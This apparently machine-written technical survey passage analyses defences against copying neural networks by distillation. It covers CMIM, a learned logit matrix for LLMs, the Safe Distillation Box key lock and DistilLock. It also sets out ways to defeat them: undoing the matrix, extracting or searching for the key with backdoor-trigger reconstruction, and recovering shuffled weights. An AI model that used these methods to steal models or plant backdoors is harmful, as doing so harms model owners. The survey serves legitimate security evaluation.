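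Ye and colleagues give no unit for these entropies, but they can't be in nats. An output's entropy in nats is never less than one minus its top probability. The accuracy and calibration error they report for the ordinary classifier imply that its average top probability was at most about 0.87, so its average entropy would have to be at least 0.13 nats. They may have divided by the maximum, $\ln 100$, which would make 0.064 about 0.29 nats. The order of the three methods is the same either way.

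They also plotted the outputs, taking three classes at a time. They kept only the probabilities for those classes, rescaled them to add up to 1 and plotted each result as a point in a triangle whose corners are the hard labels. The CMIM outputs formed tighter groups near the corners than those from label smoothing or a nasty teacher. But before plotting, they applied a power transform with $\alpha=4$, which sharpens the outputs and moves the points of any fairly confident classifier towards the corners, whereas a copier would soften the outputs. Their plots of CMI against $\alpha$ are better evidence, because they include softened outputs. For both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, CMIM had a lower peak CMI than any of the other defences they tested.

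## Whether low conditional mutual information leaves nothing to learn

In the CMIM paper, Ye and colleagues argue that a teacher with very low CMI should be undistillable, though they don't prove it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Soft labels help a student because they vary among images of the same class.
2. CMI measures that variation.
3. If CMI is low at every temperature, the student gains nothing over label smoothing.

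They caution that label smoothing also draws a teacher's outputs for each class closer together, yet students can still beat the LS student by learning from such a teacher. Compact outputs are therefore not enough to prevent this, and the argument doesn't establish how compact they would have to be.

### Teachers trained to have high CMI

The best evidence for the first premise comes from the same group's 2024 work on better teachers, in which they tried to do the opposite. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary trained classifiers to raise both the log-probability of the right class and the CMI. They then distilled the original and fine-tuned teachers into the same students on CIFAR-100. The table shows the results for standard distillation.

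| Teacher and student | Teacher's CMI in nats, before and after | Teacher's accuracy, before and after | Student alone | Student of original teacher | Student of high-CMI teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, ResNet-20 | 0.158, 0.443 | 72.34%, 72.09% | 69.06% | 70.66% | 70.84% |
| VGG-13, VGG-8 | 0.015, 0.130 | 74.64%, 73.96% | 70.36% | 72.98% | 73.83% |
| ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | 0.009, 0.107 | 79.34%, 78.45% | 64.60% | 67.35% | 70.23% |

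The fine-tuned teachers were less accurate than the originals, but their students were more accurate, by 0.04 to 3.32 points, across all 12 teacher–student pairs and all 11 distillation methods tested. The gains were larger when the student had less data. With 5% of the training images, a ResNet-20 reached 52.30% with the original teacher and 58.02% with the high-CMI one. With 75% of the images, the difference was only 0.15 points. In another test, the student trained on CIFAR-10 without any images from five of the ten classes. With the original teacher, it never recognised those classes. With the high-CMI teacher, it correctly classified up to 84% of the images in one of them.

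Softer outputs alone don't explain these gains. Teachers trained with label smoothing, or with a reward for high entropy, had more spread-out outputs but low CMI, and their students did worse. Changing the temperatures of the original teacher and its student didn't close the gap either.

More variation helps a student only if it is accurate. An owner could raise CMI by adding random noise to every output, but the noise would teach a student nothing useful. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 whose training had stopped early had a higher CMI than the version trained for high CMI (0.996 against 0.865), but its student scored lower (71.25% against 71.54%). Ye and colleagues also tested accuracy on artificial data with known class probabilities. In the hardest version, the high-CMI teacher's outputs were closer to the true probabilities than an ordinary teacher's, and its student scored 57.02% instead of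 56.32%. A student trained on the true probabilities scored 57.21%.

A defence needs the reverse of this result to hold, so that low CMI makes a teacher useless. The same table gives reason to doubt that it does. The original ResNet-50 had a CMI of only 0.009 nats on its training images, yet it raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 2.75 points over training alone, and by 5.75 points with decoupled knowledge distillation (DKD). The ResNet-56 had about 19 times as much CMI but raised its student's accuracy by only 1.6 points. These CMI values are for $T=1$, while the students in the table trained at $T=4$, where the ResNet-50's CMI may have been much higher. That is a good reason to minimize CMI at every temperature, as CMIM does, but it isn't evidence that doing so is enough.

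### One sampled label and the whole vector

CMIM's measure describes how much a single class, drawn at random from the classifier's output probabilities, reveals about the picture. A buyer receives all the probabilities, which can reveal far more.

Suppose two pictures of the same class produce the outputs (0.998, 0.0011, 0.0009) and (0.998, 0.0009, 0.0011). Their mean is (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), so the CMI is

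$$0.0011\ln 1.1 + 0.0009\ln 0.9 \approx 0.00001 \text{ nats.}$$

A randomly drawn class gives almost no information about which picture it came from, but anyone who sees the vectors can tell the pictures apart by the order of the last two classes. If the pictures are equally likely, the vector carries $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information about which picture produced it, about 70,000 times the CMI. Changing the temperature doesn't let CMIM detect the difference, because the CMI stays below 0.0001 nats at every temperature.

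This can happen because the sampled-label CMI is only a lower bound on the information in the vector. The drawn class depends on the picture only through the vector, so it can't carry more information about the picture than the vector does. Ye and colleagues (2024) prove the same kind of inequality for a network's internal features. This helped them because raising the CMI of the output raises the minimum amount of information in those features. A defence has to reduce the information itself, and lowering a lower bound doesn't force the actual amount down.

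A copier can try to enlarge the small differences with DKD, which rescales the wrong-class probabilities so that they add up to 1 on their own. At $T=1$, the example's 0.0011 and 0.0009 become 0.55 and 0.45, and the CMI of the rescaled values is 0.005 nats, 500 times as high as before. At $T=4$, which softens the contrast between the two classes, it is only 0.0003 nats. In the tests of CMIM, however, any differences DKD magnified weren't enough for a student to outperform the LS student, either at $T=1$ on ImageNet or at $T=4$ on the two smaller datasets.

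Enlarging the small differences among the wrong classes' probabilities helps a copier only if those differences reflect real resemblances between classes. If CMIM shrinks the differences but keeps the order of the wrong classes, a copier could recover much of what a normal teacher shows, but if the remaining order is mostly noise from training, the copier would magnify that noise. Comparing how a CMIM teacher and a normal one rank the wrong classes would help to settle this, but the CMIM paper doesn't report such a comparison.

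Soft labels can also carry information about inputs other than their own. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), teachers memorized a finite set of inputs and labels. Students trained on the teachers' soft labels for only part of the set learned something about the labels of the inputs they had never seen. CMI measures only what an output reveals about its own input, so it doesn't directly measure this kind of leak.

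### What rounding would change

Rounding makes the second premise more nearly true. An API that returns three decimals gives (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) for both pictures in the example, and no rescaling can separate them. Four decimals would preserve the difference. Low CMI and rounding work well together because CMIM shrinks the differences and rounding removes those that are small enough.

Rounding to three decimal places doesn't hide every small difference, because 0.00151 and 0.00149 still become 0.002 and 0.001. A copier might also send slightly altered versions of a picture and average the answers. If the alterations push a probability back and forth across a rounding boundary, the average reveals some of the missing digits.

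CMIM is also probably not responsible for all of the protection. The CIFAR-100 classifier that Ullah and Khojasteh measured typically gave the other 99 classes a combined probability of about 0.006, an average of 0.00006 each. Reporting only three decimals would turn most of those values into zeros without any special training.

### From one vector per class to label smoothing

For standard distillation, it is possible to say fairly precisely what low CMI does. Let $p$ be the teacher's softened output for a picture and $s$ the mean softened output for its class. The gradient on student logit $i$ is $T(q_i-p_i)$. If the copier replaced each output with the class mean, the gradient would change by $T(p_i-s_i)$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the sum of the differences $|p_i-s_i|$ to $\sqrt{2D(p\,\|\,s)}$. Averaged over all pictures, the total change in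 the gradient is therefore at most

$$T\sqrt{2\,\text{CMI}_T}$$

where $\text{CMI}_T$ is the CMI at the copier's temperature. In the example with two pictures, this limit is about 0.05 at $T=4$, and the actual change is 0.026. A student that starts by giving all three classes equal probability has a total gradient of about 3.2, so it would train almost as if both pictures had the same soft label.

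This supports the third premise for the standard loss, but it doesn't cover methods that rescale the outputs first. It also shows only that the teacher acts like a table with one vector per class. That table is ordinary label smoothing only if each vector spreads its wrong-class probability evenly, and low CMI doesn't require that. A teacher that gave every cat picture the same output, with 0.90 for "cat" and 0.08 for "dog", would have zero CMI for that class but would still teach a student that cats look more like dogs than like trucks.

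*Delving Deep into Label Smoothing* (2020) proposes training on vectors of this kind. The method builds one soft label per class from the model's own predictions and updates it after every epoch, so the labels reflect similarities between classes that uniform smoothing ignores. If class vectors like these produce a better student than uniform smoothing, a teacher with zero CMI can be distillable under the strict definition. A known attack averages the teacher's outputs within each class, but against CMIM its student didn't beat the LS student. The owner would lose little in any case, because a competitor with labelled data can build such vectors from its own model.

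### Inputs that the training never covered

A copier can also send inputs unlike the training images, such as photographs of objects outside the classes, blends of a cat and a truck, or random noise. These inputs have no true class, so their CMI isn't defined. The output has to change from one class's vector to the other's somewhere between a cat and a truck, and a series of blended pictures would show where and how.

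Experiments on "subliminal learning" show how much a network's outputs can reveal on meaningless inputs. In the basic set-up that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes, a teacher learns to classify MNIST digits but also has extra outputs that represent no class and that the training loss ignores. A student then learns to reproduce only those extra outputs, on images of pure noise. It is trained without digits, labels or the teacher's digit scores, but it still classifies digits much better than chance. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student in the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues scored over 50% on MNIST after training on three extra outputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that freely chosen noise inputs and extra outputs reveal detailed information about the teacher, while a student limited to MNIST images and digit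 scores has fewer ways to probe it.

These results don't transfer directly to a commercial classifier. An API wouldn't normally return outputs that have no use, and a copier wouldn't usually have the teacher's initial weights, which the student starts from in these experiments. A copier might have them if the owner had fine-tuned a public model. The experiments do show that similar outputs on ordinary pictures don't determine what a copier can learn from strange ones.

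### Measuring information in the whole vector

In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want to protect a language model whose API returns a logit for every possible next token. They define conditional mutual information (CMI) on the whole logit vector, $Z$. If $X$ is the text so far and $Y$ is the correct next token, they try to lower $I(X;Z\,|\,Y)$, the information that the logit vector gives about the text beyond what the correct token gives.

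Their defence leaves the model unchanged and multiplies its logits by a learned matrix $M$, so the API returns $Z'=MZ$. Their theorem states that

$$I(X;Z\,|\,Y) \ge I(X;Z'\,|\,Y).$$

Since $Z$ determines $Z'$, the information $Z$ carries about $X$ given $Y$ equals the information $Z'$ carries plus whatever $Z$ adds once $Z'$ is known. This added information, $I(X;Z\,|\,Z',Y)$, can't be negative, so $Z'$ carries no more information about $X$ given $Y$ than $Z$ does.

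The reduction in CMI is zero whenever $M$ is invertible. Suppose a matrix adds half the "cat" logit to the "truck" logit. The cat picture's logits of 10, 6, 4 and −2 become 10, 6, 4 and 3, which makes a truck look almost as similar to a cat as a fox does. Anyone who knows the matrix can subtract 5, half the cat logit, from the last logit and recover the original. The student is trained on a false resemblance, but no information is lost. Fang and colleagues write that the theorem makes matrix transformations universally beneficial for reducing CMI, but this overstates the result, because the inequality also holds when CMI stays the same.

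Their own matrix is very probably invertible. A full matrix would be enormous, with one row and one column per token, so they use $M = E + AB$, where $E$ is the identity matrix, $A$ has 32 columns and $B$ has 32 rows. Such a matrix is invertible exactly when the small 32-by-32 matrix $E_{32}+BA$ is, where $E_{32}$ is the identity of that size, and then

$$M^{-1} = E - A\,(E_{32}+BA)^{-1}B.$$

Training starts with $B=0$, which makes $M$ the identity, and nothing in the loss pushes $M$ towards being exactly non-invertible. Even if $M$ became non-invertible, it could erase at most 32 directions in a space with one dimension per token in the model's vocabulary.

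CMI measured on the whole vector can overstate what a student could learn. If every text produces a slightly different vector, the vector identifies the text completely and the CMI is at its maximum, even if the differences are too small for any student to learn. The sampled-label CMI that CMIM uses has the opposite problem, because it can be close to zero when useful differences remain.

### How the matrix misleads a student

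Fang and colleagues can't calculate the whole-vector CMI for a language model, so they train the matrix on a substitute. They take a smaller model as a surrogate student and calculate two gradients of its distillation loss, $g$ from the original logits and $g'$ from the transformed ones. The loss for the matrix is

$$L_M = L_{CE} + \lambda\,\frac{\langle g, g'\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g'\|}$$

The cross-entropy $L_{CE}$ keeps the correct next token likely. The second term is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so minimizing it turns the student's updates away from the direction the original teacher would give. To save computing, the cosine uses only the gradients of the student's second-to-last layer. It starts at 1, stays there for about 300 steps and eventually settles near −0.2, an angle of about 102 degrees.

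They acknowledge having no rigorous proof that connects this loss to mutual information. The loss resembles a 2020 defence for image classifiers by Orekondy and colleagues, which also altered outputs to change the direction of a surrogate student's gradient.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as teachers, with smaller models from the same families as their students. Half of each student's loss came from the correct text and half from the teacher's logits. The table shows some results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH-500, a harder set. AlphaNet is a distillation method that replaces the KL divergence with an adjustable divergence.

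| Task and student | Method | Correct text only | With original teacher | With defended teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | AlphaNet | 58.83% | 62.93% | 50.95% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 58.83% | 62.85% | 58.53% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B | Standard | 68.39% | 73.09% | 71.65% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | Standard | 46.85% | 46.25% | 42.91% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | Standard | 49.40% | 50.80% | 44.00% |

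The first row, their lead example, shows a fall of 12 points, but a copier who ignored the logits would lose only 4.1. The third row is worse for the owner, because the student still gained more than 3 points from the defended teacher. Across all methods and tasks in the main experiments, 11 of 52 students did better with the defended teacher than with the correct text alone.

The large losses also seem to come from the matrix misleading the student, much as a nasty teacher does, rather than from missing information. Fang and colleagues point out that if the logits revealed nothing beyond the correct token, distillation would become ordinary training on the correct text. Removing information should therefore lower the 1.5B student's score only to about 58.83%. It fell to 50.95%, so the transformed logits must have harmed its training. Some students even got stuck repeating the same line.

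### Trying to undo the matrix

A copier doesn't know $M$, but the API applies the same matrix to every query. Someone who had saved the model's logits before the defence began could estimate $M$ by regressing the new logits on the saved ones. Without saved logits, a copier could train a small extra matrix together with the student. The copier would train the student's own logits on the correct text, and train the extra matrix to convert them into the distorted logits that the API returns. After training, the copier would discard the extra matrix.

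Fang and colleagues test neither attack. They vary the distillation method, the size of the student and the weight on the teacher's logits, but they always use the transformed logits as a genuine target. They don't test simpler adaptations either, because they tuned the training settings for the original teacher and kept them for the defended one. The matrix also did less harm to students that weren't used to train it. On GSM8K, it lowered accuracy by an average of 8.79 points for the surrogate students and 4.52 for the others.

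Markov knowledge distillation already includes a trainable transform, a form of learned correction. It succeeded against nasty teachers but failed when Ye and colleagues used it against CMIM. That is the only attack of this kind tested on CMIM, and none has been tested on the language-model defence.

### Lowering CMI to protect training images

Lowering CMI is a more natural defence against model inversion than against distillation. In a model inversion attack, someone queries a classifier to reconstruct the pictures it learned from, such as the faces behind a face-recognition system. *Stealthy Shield Defense* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lowers the sampled-label CMI after training to prevent this. For each query, the defence draws a class from a sharpened version of the output and moves the output towards that class's average. It can move the output only up to a distance proportional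 to the output's entropy, so confident answers hardly change.

The strongest attack tested on a face classifier trained on pictures of celebrities used only hard labels. A separate classifier recognised the right person in 50.2% of this attack's reconstructions without the defence and in 1.2% with it. For an attack that used the full probabilities, the defence lowered this rate from 18.0% to 3.2%. The defence also lowered the face classifier's accuracy from 92.1% to 87.1%.

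The attacker here wants to know what a particular class's pictures look like, so reducing what outputs reveal about pictures addresses the threat directly. A copier only needs to learn how to classify, which doesn't require reconstructing any pictures. Zhuang and colleagues don't test distillation, so their results give no direct evidence that lowering CMI this way would prevent it. Part of the protection also comes from changing the top class on some queries, which CMIM isn't designed to do.

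## Teaching only students who hold a secret key

The defences described so far spoil distillation for partners and paying licensees as well as for copiers. The Safe Distillation Box (SDB) gives everyone accurate predictions, but only users with a secret key get probabilities useful for distillation. Ye and colleagues, a different group from the one behind CMIM, posted the design in 2021 and presented it at AAAI in 2022.

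### Blending in the key

The key $\kappa$ is an image of random coloured noise, the same size as the classifier's inputs. For CIFAR pictures, which have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, it consists of 3,072 numbers. An authorized user mixes it half and half with each picture $x$:

$$\tilde{x} = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 \kappa$$

The teacher receives the keyed picture $\tilde{x}$, while the student receives the plain picture $x$. The student trains on the true label of $x$ and the teacher's softened output for $\tilde{x}$, so it learns to classify ordinary pictures and doesn't need the key after training.

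An ordinary classifier copes badly with so much noise. A ResNet-18 that scored 95.05% on plain CIFAR-10 pictures scored 43.94% on keyed ones, and another fell from 78.24% to 19.69% on CIFAR-100. The owner therefore has to train the classifier to read keyed pictures as well. The training minimizes a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{cls} + L_{dis} + L_{kp}$$

Write $p$ for the SDB classifier's output on a plain picture and $\tilde{p}$ for its output on the keyed version. The classification loss is the cross-entropy with the true label for both:

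$$L_{cls} = H(y,p) + H(y,\tilde{p})$$

Ye and colleagues call this part key embedding. It makes both outputs accurate but does not stop students from learning without the key. With a ResNet-18 teacher trained on CIFAR-100 using key embedding alone, a MobileNetV2 student reached 73.17% accuracy without the key and 73.20% with it.

### Disturbing the outputs on plain pictures

The disturbance loss spoils the probabilities that users without the key receive. It compares them with $r$, the output of an ordinary trained classifier on the same plain picture:

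$$L_{dis} = -\omega D(r_T\,\|\,p_T) + \omega D(\tilde{p}\,\|\,p)$$

The first term, which is also the term that makes a teacher "nasty", pushes the softened output away from the ordinary classifier's, at $T=4$ on CIFAR-10 and $T=20$ on CIFAR-100. The second term limits the damage to the predictions by pulling the plain output towards the keyed output. The weight $\omega$ applies to both terms, which change the classifier only through its outputs on plain pictures.

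The two terms are compatible because the second is computed at $T=1$. For the four-class cat picture, "truck" had a probability of 0.000006 at that temperature. Suppose training raises it to 0.001 and slightly lowers the other three probabilities. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs is only about 0.001 at $T=1$, so the second term barely penalizes the change. At $T=4$, however, the probability of "truck" rises from 3% to 10%.

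This arrangement is weak against a copier who distils at $T=1$, because that copier trains on exactly the probabilities that the owner has moved towards the useful, keyed ones.

### Preserving and augmenting the keyed outputs

The preservation loss covers only keyed pictures:

$$L_{kp} = \|\tilde{p}_T - r_T\|^2 + \eta L_{aug}$$

Its squared difference keeps the keyed output close to what the ordinary classifier returns for the plain picture. The augmentation loss $L_{aug}$, with weight $\eta$, aims to make the SDB classifier a better teacher than the ordinary one. It pushes the keyed output away from the ordinary classifier's output $r$ and towards $g$, the output of an untrained network with random weights:

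$$L_{aug} = -D(r_\tau\,\|\,\tilde{p}_\tau) + D(g_\tau\,\|\,\tilde{p}_\tau)$$

Ye and colleagues describe this as a search for new knowledge, with the untrained network restricting where the classifier searches. They let the temperature $\tau$ go to infinity, which turns the KL divergences into squared distances between logits. Let $a$ be the ordinary classifier's logits, $b$ the untrained network's and $z$ the SDB classifier's logits for the keyed picture. Apart from a scaling factor, the loss becomes

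$$-\tfrac12\|a-z\|^2 + \tfrac12\|b-z\|^2 = (a-b)\cdot z + \text{constant}.$$

The terms in $\|z\|^2$ cancel, so the gradient is $a-b$ whatever the keyed logits are. The loss has no minimum, and only the other losses stop it from pushing the logits further.

If the untrained network's logits are all close to zero, the push shrinks the ordinary classifier's logits toward zero. A small step turns the cat picture's logits of 10, 6, 4 and −2 into 9, 5.4, 3.6 and −1.8, which is the same as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.11. Much of the "new knowledge" may therefore be softening, and the keyed outputs that Ye and colleagues plot are indeed smoother than a normal classifier's.

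A student can soften an ordinary teacher's outputs without a key, but temperature probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On CIFAR-10, a five-layer student of an ordinary teacher reached at most 87.71% accuracy across four temperatures, while a student with the key to an SDB teacher reached 88.45%.

### What students gained and lost

Ye and colleagues trained students with and without the key and compared them with students of ordinary and nasty teachers. All these students also used the true labels.

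| Data and teacher | Student | No teacher | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher | SDB, no key | SDB, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Five-layer network | 86.57% | 88.06% | 83.38% | 85.15% | 88.45% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ResNetC-20 | 92.28% | 92.09% | 88.65% | 90.69% | 92.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ResNetC-32 | 93.04% | 92.84% | 90.76% | 93.22% | 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 95.05% | 95.41% | 94.07% | 92.91% | 95.50% |
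| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 68.92% | 72.67% | 2.58% | 60.83% | 73.68% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.26% | 74.39% | 65.42% | 64.15% | 74.88% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 78.24% | 79.24% | 73.64% | 75.75% | 79.86% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | 68.92% | 72.23% | 3.60% | 61.63% | 73.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.26% | 74.29% | 64.93% | 70.34% | 74.77% |
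| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 78.24% | 79.57% | 74.68% | 75.68% | 80.22% |

With the key, every student scored 0.09 to 1.27 points higher than it did with a normal teacher.

Without the key, nine of the ten students did worse than when trained alone. The exception is ResNetC-32, which scored 0.18 points higher than when trained alone and 0.11 points higher than with the key. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but the lock had no visible effect on this student. An ordinary teacher didn't help it either, so the owner had little benefit to withhold.

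The lock also does less harm than a nasty teacher in eight of the ten rows, with the largest difference for MobileNetV2. This is probably partly because the same weights must produce bad soft labels for plain pictures and good ones for keyed pictures. When Ye and colleagues added key embedding to a nasty ResNet-18, the unauthorized MobileNetV2 student's accuracy rose from 2.58% to 68.12%. The authorized student reached only 68.89%, about the same as when trained alone, so combining the two older ideas produced neither a strong lock nor a good teacher. The preservation loss supplied most of the benefit to authorized users.

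Another test removed one part of the training at a time, with the five-layer network as the student on CIFAR-10. Without preservation, even the student with the key got only 84.55%, below the 86.57% it reached when trained alone. When disturbance was removed, the student without the key reached 97.21% according to the table. That is hard to believe, since it is nearly four points above the student's own teacher and higher than every other CIFAR-10 accuracy in the paper. It looks like a misprint, perhaps for 87.21%, which would be close to the 87.89% that the same student reached with key embedding alone.

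A copier with labels can ignore a harmful teacher, so the lock can deprive the MobileNetV2 copier of only the 3.75 points that a normal ResNet-18 teacher would have added, not the 12.85 points that separate students with and without the key. A copier without labels can still train on the teacher's top classes, as with any defence that keeps them accurate.

### Four temperatures and three random keys

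Ye and colleagues tested two attacks on the lock, both with the five-layer student on CIFAR-10. In the first, the copier changed the temperature.

| Temperature | Student of SDB teacher, no key | Student of SDB teacher, with key | Student of normal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.20% | 87.25% | 87.25% |
| 4 | 85.15% | 88.45% | 87.71% |
| 8 | 85.72% | 88.11% | 87.48% |
| 16 | 86.25% | 88.39% | 87.59% |

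The table shows that the lock's strength depends on temperature, although they conclude that performance stays stable and that the design is robust. The lock fails at $T=1$, as one would expect from the second term of the disturbance loss. The student without the key reached 87.20% there, which is above the 86.57% it reached alone and level with both the normal teacher's student and the authorized one. The lock works best at $T=4$, the temperature for which the owner trained the disturbance, and gets weaker again above that.

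An authorized student still does better at higher temperatures, so the key keeps some value. But an unauthorized copier can benefit from the teacher just by skipping the softening step. Ye and colleagues don't report testing this on CIFAR-100, where the lock appeared strongest and all the students distilled at $T=20$.

The second attack replaced the key with random noise images. Three of these gave students accuracies of 85.24%, 83.57% and 85.72%, all below training alone. The comparison lists 87.25% for the right key, which matches its result at $T=1$ rather than the 88.45% it reached at $T=4$. If the random keys were tried at $T=4$, the gap between the right key and the random ones at the same temperature is larger than the one shown. If all the students distilled at $T=1$, a copier would have done better by using no key.

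Trying three random keys is a weak test of security, because a key consists of 3,072 numbers and nobody would expect to guess it by luck. A serious attacker would search for the key rather than guess at random.

### Searching for the key as for a backdoor trigger

Ye and colleagues took the idea of the key from backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a classifier's training so that it behaves normally until a picture contains a certain pattern, the trigger, and then returns a class that the attacker chose. One common version, called Blend, mixes the trigger into the whole picture:

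$$\pi(x) = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the trigger pattern. With $\alpha=0.5$, this is SDB's formula. A backdoor attacker picks a small $\alpha$ so that people don't notice the trigger, but SDB's users have no reason to make theirs hard to see. More importantly, a backdoor trigger sends every picture to the same class, while SDB's key leaves the top class unchanged and changes the probabilities below it.

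Good methods exist for reconstructing the triggers of backdoored classifiers. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) uses access to the model and ten clean pictures per class. For each class in turn, it adjusts a pattern by gradient descent until the pattern makes the model assign the pictures to that class. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the patterns it found worked on 99.74% of test pictures, compared with 90.75% for an older method, Neural Cleanse. The reconstructed patterns worked even though they often differed from the original triggers.

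SDB's second-best protection against such a search is that the copier has no single target class to aim for. But the losses used to train SDB suggest other targets. The classifier is accurate on pictures blended with the right key (93.35% on CIFAR-10), while blending in a random noise image ruins most classifiers' accuracy. A copier with a few labelled pictures could therefore search for a noise image that SDB still classifies correctly when it is blended with those pictures. Searching for accuracy alone might produce a useless image such as plain grey, which only lowers the contrast. To rule that out, the copier could train an ordinary classifier and also require SDB's outputs to resemble its softened outputs, because the preservation loss trained the keyed outputs to have that resemblance.

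Ye and colleagues didn't try any form of trigger reconstruction, and the success rates from *UNICORN* don't directly apply here, because forcing one class is easier than restoring a whole vector of useful probabilities for every picture. *UNICORN* also assumes that the trigger changes the picture only a little, a constraint that a copier would have to drop.

One of SDB's stated goals is uniqueness, meaning that an attacker with access to the model should be unable to learn the key or obtain a second one that works. Research on backdoors gives reason to doubt that ordinary training achieves this. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that a classifier maps many different patterns to the same region of its internal features. They took the average difference between the features of pictures with and without the trigger as a direction, then searched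 for new patterns that shifted pictures' features in that direction. These patterns still succeeded more than 90% of the time after defences had cut the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing. Finding the direction this way requires a known trigger, which someone copying SDB wouldn't have. However, they found that a standard attack aimed only at the target class could reach the same region.

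An owner could try to make the lock more exact. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) describes two backdoor designs with this effect. One, from *Gradient Shaping* (2023), shrinks the range of patterns around the trigger that work, which makes them harder for gradient descent to find. The other trains the classifier to ignore patterns that only nearly match the trigger. This exactness would be a drawback for SDB, because the key could stop working after a user's software compresses or resizes the keyed picture. Hwang and Seok also cite cryptographic constructions of backdoors that no efficient attacker can replicate. SDB's uniqueness goal requires this property, but its random image and three losses don't provide it.

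### Searching with queries alone

Gradient descent on the key requires the classifier's weights. An API customer can only send queries, and estimating one gradient by changing each of the 3,072 values separately would take 3,073 queries per picture. Some searches need fewer queries, such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps mostly the ones that help. *DeBackdoor* (2025) uses it to reconstruct triggers from query access and limited data.

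The number of queries an attacker needs to find a trigger depends on what they learn from wrong guesses. Hwang and Seok prove this with sets of possible classifiers, each with one working trigger from a known list. With 48 possibilities, an attacker who learns only whether a guess worked needs up to 47 queries. If the classifier returns a class label for each wrong guess, 5 queries are enough in one construction and 15 in another. The counts differ because the labels rule out different possibilities, even though both constructions return each label equally often. Hwang and Seok confirmed the numbers with trained CIFAR-10 classifiers.

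A real key isn't on a short list, so these counts don't show how long SDB would withstand an attack. But SDB returns a full probability vector for every wrong key, which can reveal much more than a label. If the vector improves gradually as a guess gets closer to the key, the copier can use that improvement to guide the next guess. An owner could check this by blending the key with increasing amounts of noise and measuring the outputs, but Ye and colleagues report no such measurement.

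### One key for every customer

A copier may not need to search for the key, because SDB has one key per model and every authorized user holds it. If one user leaks or resells the key, whoever receives it gets everything a licensee gets.

The key is also easy to extract from keyed pictures. Someone who has one keyed picture and its original can compute $\kappa = 2\tilde{x} - x$. Someone without the originals can estimate the key by averaging many keyed pictures, because the pictures differ while the key stays the same. Doubling the average of 1,000 keyed pictures and subtracting the average ordinary picture would typically give each value of the key to within about 1% of its range. The key and every picture that contains it therefore need the same protection in transit as a password.

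Withdrawing one user's access is harder still, because the owner trained the key into the weights over 200 epochs. To cancel it, the owner must train again with a new key and send that key to every other user. Any copy of the old model that a customer has will still accept the old key. The owner could train in a separate key for each user, but the classifier would then have to respond to more patterns, which might make one easier to find. Ye and colleagues did not test either option.

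The lock also doesn't protect students trained with the key. Such a student is an ordinary classifier, so if its owner publishes it or sells access to it, anyone can distil it without a key. The student can also be more accurate than its teacher. On CIFAR-100, the two ResNet-18 students with the key beat their SDB teachers by 2.6 and 3.2 points.

The owner of an API can at least see which accounts use the key. For typical pictures, a half-and-half blend has a correlation of around 0.7 with the noise image, while a plain picture's correlation with 3,072 independent random values would rarely be more than a few hundredths from zero. A company that hosts the model without knowing the key could look for keyed queries with a detector such as the one in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), which finds and removes backdoor triggers in single pictures using only the classifier's predictions. That detector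 may have more trouble with a pattern that covers the whole picture than with a local one. Detecting keyed queries would show that an account has the key, but not who leaked it.

Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) address that problem, which they note SDB leaves open, in *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*. They give each authorized device a slightly different teacher. Tiny manufacturing differences in the device's chip determine a string of bits, and the device adds a matching pattern to the teacher's logits. The method doesn't prevent distillation, but a student picks up the pattern in the process, so the owner can examine a suspicious student, identify the device and cancel its access. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove the pattern, but long retraining or direct changes to the student's internal features can weaken it.

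### Later locks on distillation

Few later designs let some users distil and stop others. The closest is *DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a system for language models. It assumes that the teacher's owner sends the model to a customer's device, so that the customer can train a student on private data without uploading it. The customer can read any of the teacher's weights except those in a secure enclave, a sealed part of the device's processor.

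The owner shuffles the weights and keeps their order secret inside the enclave. Suppose a neuron multiplies the inputs (3, 5) by the weights (2, 7) and adds the results, giving 41. The customer holds the weights as (7, 2). If the enclave swaps the inputs to (5, 3), the answer is still 41, but without the swap it is 31. In a large model, wrong orders at every layer turn the logits into noise. The enclave reorders only the embedded input text, and the rest of the model preserves that order, so the enclave does at most about 1% of the computing.

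Authorized students improved on two question-answering tests, while the accuracy of unauthorized students fell sharply. Mohanty and colleagues also let attackers start a copy from the shuffled weights and train it on labelled data. Across 32 combinations of model and task, these copies averaged 0.98 times the accuracy of copies that started from random weights, compared with 1.69 times for copies that started from the true weights. Their argument that nobody can guess the order is sound, since a model with $d$ dimensions has $d!$ possible orders. But it doesn't cover an attacker who works out the order, for example by matching the shuffled weights to those of a public model that the owner fine-tuned to make the teacher.

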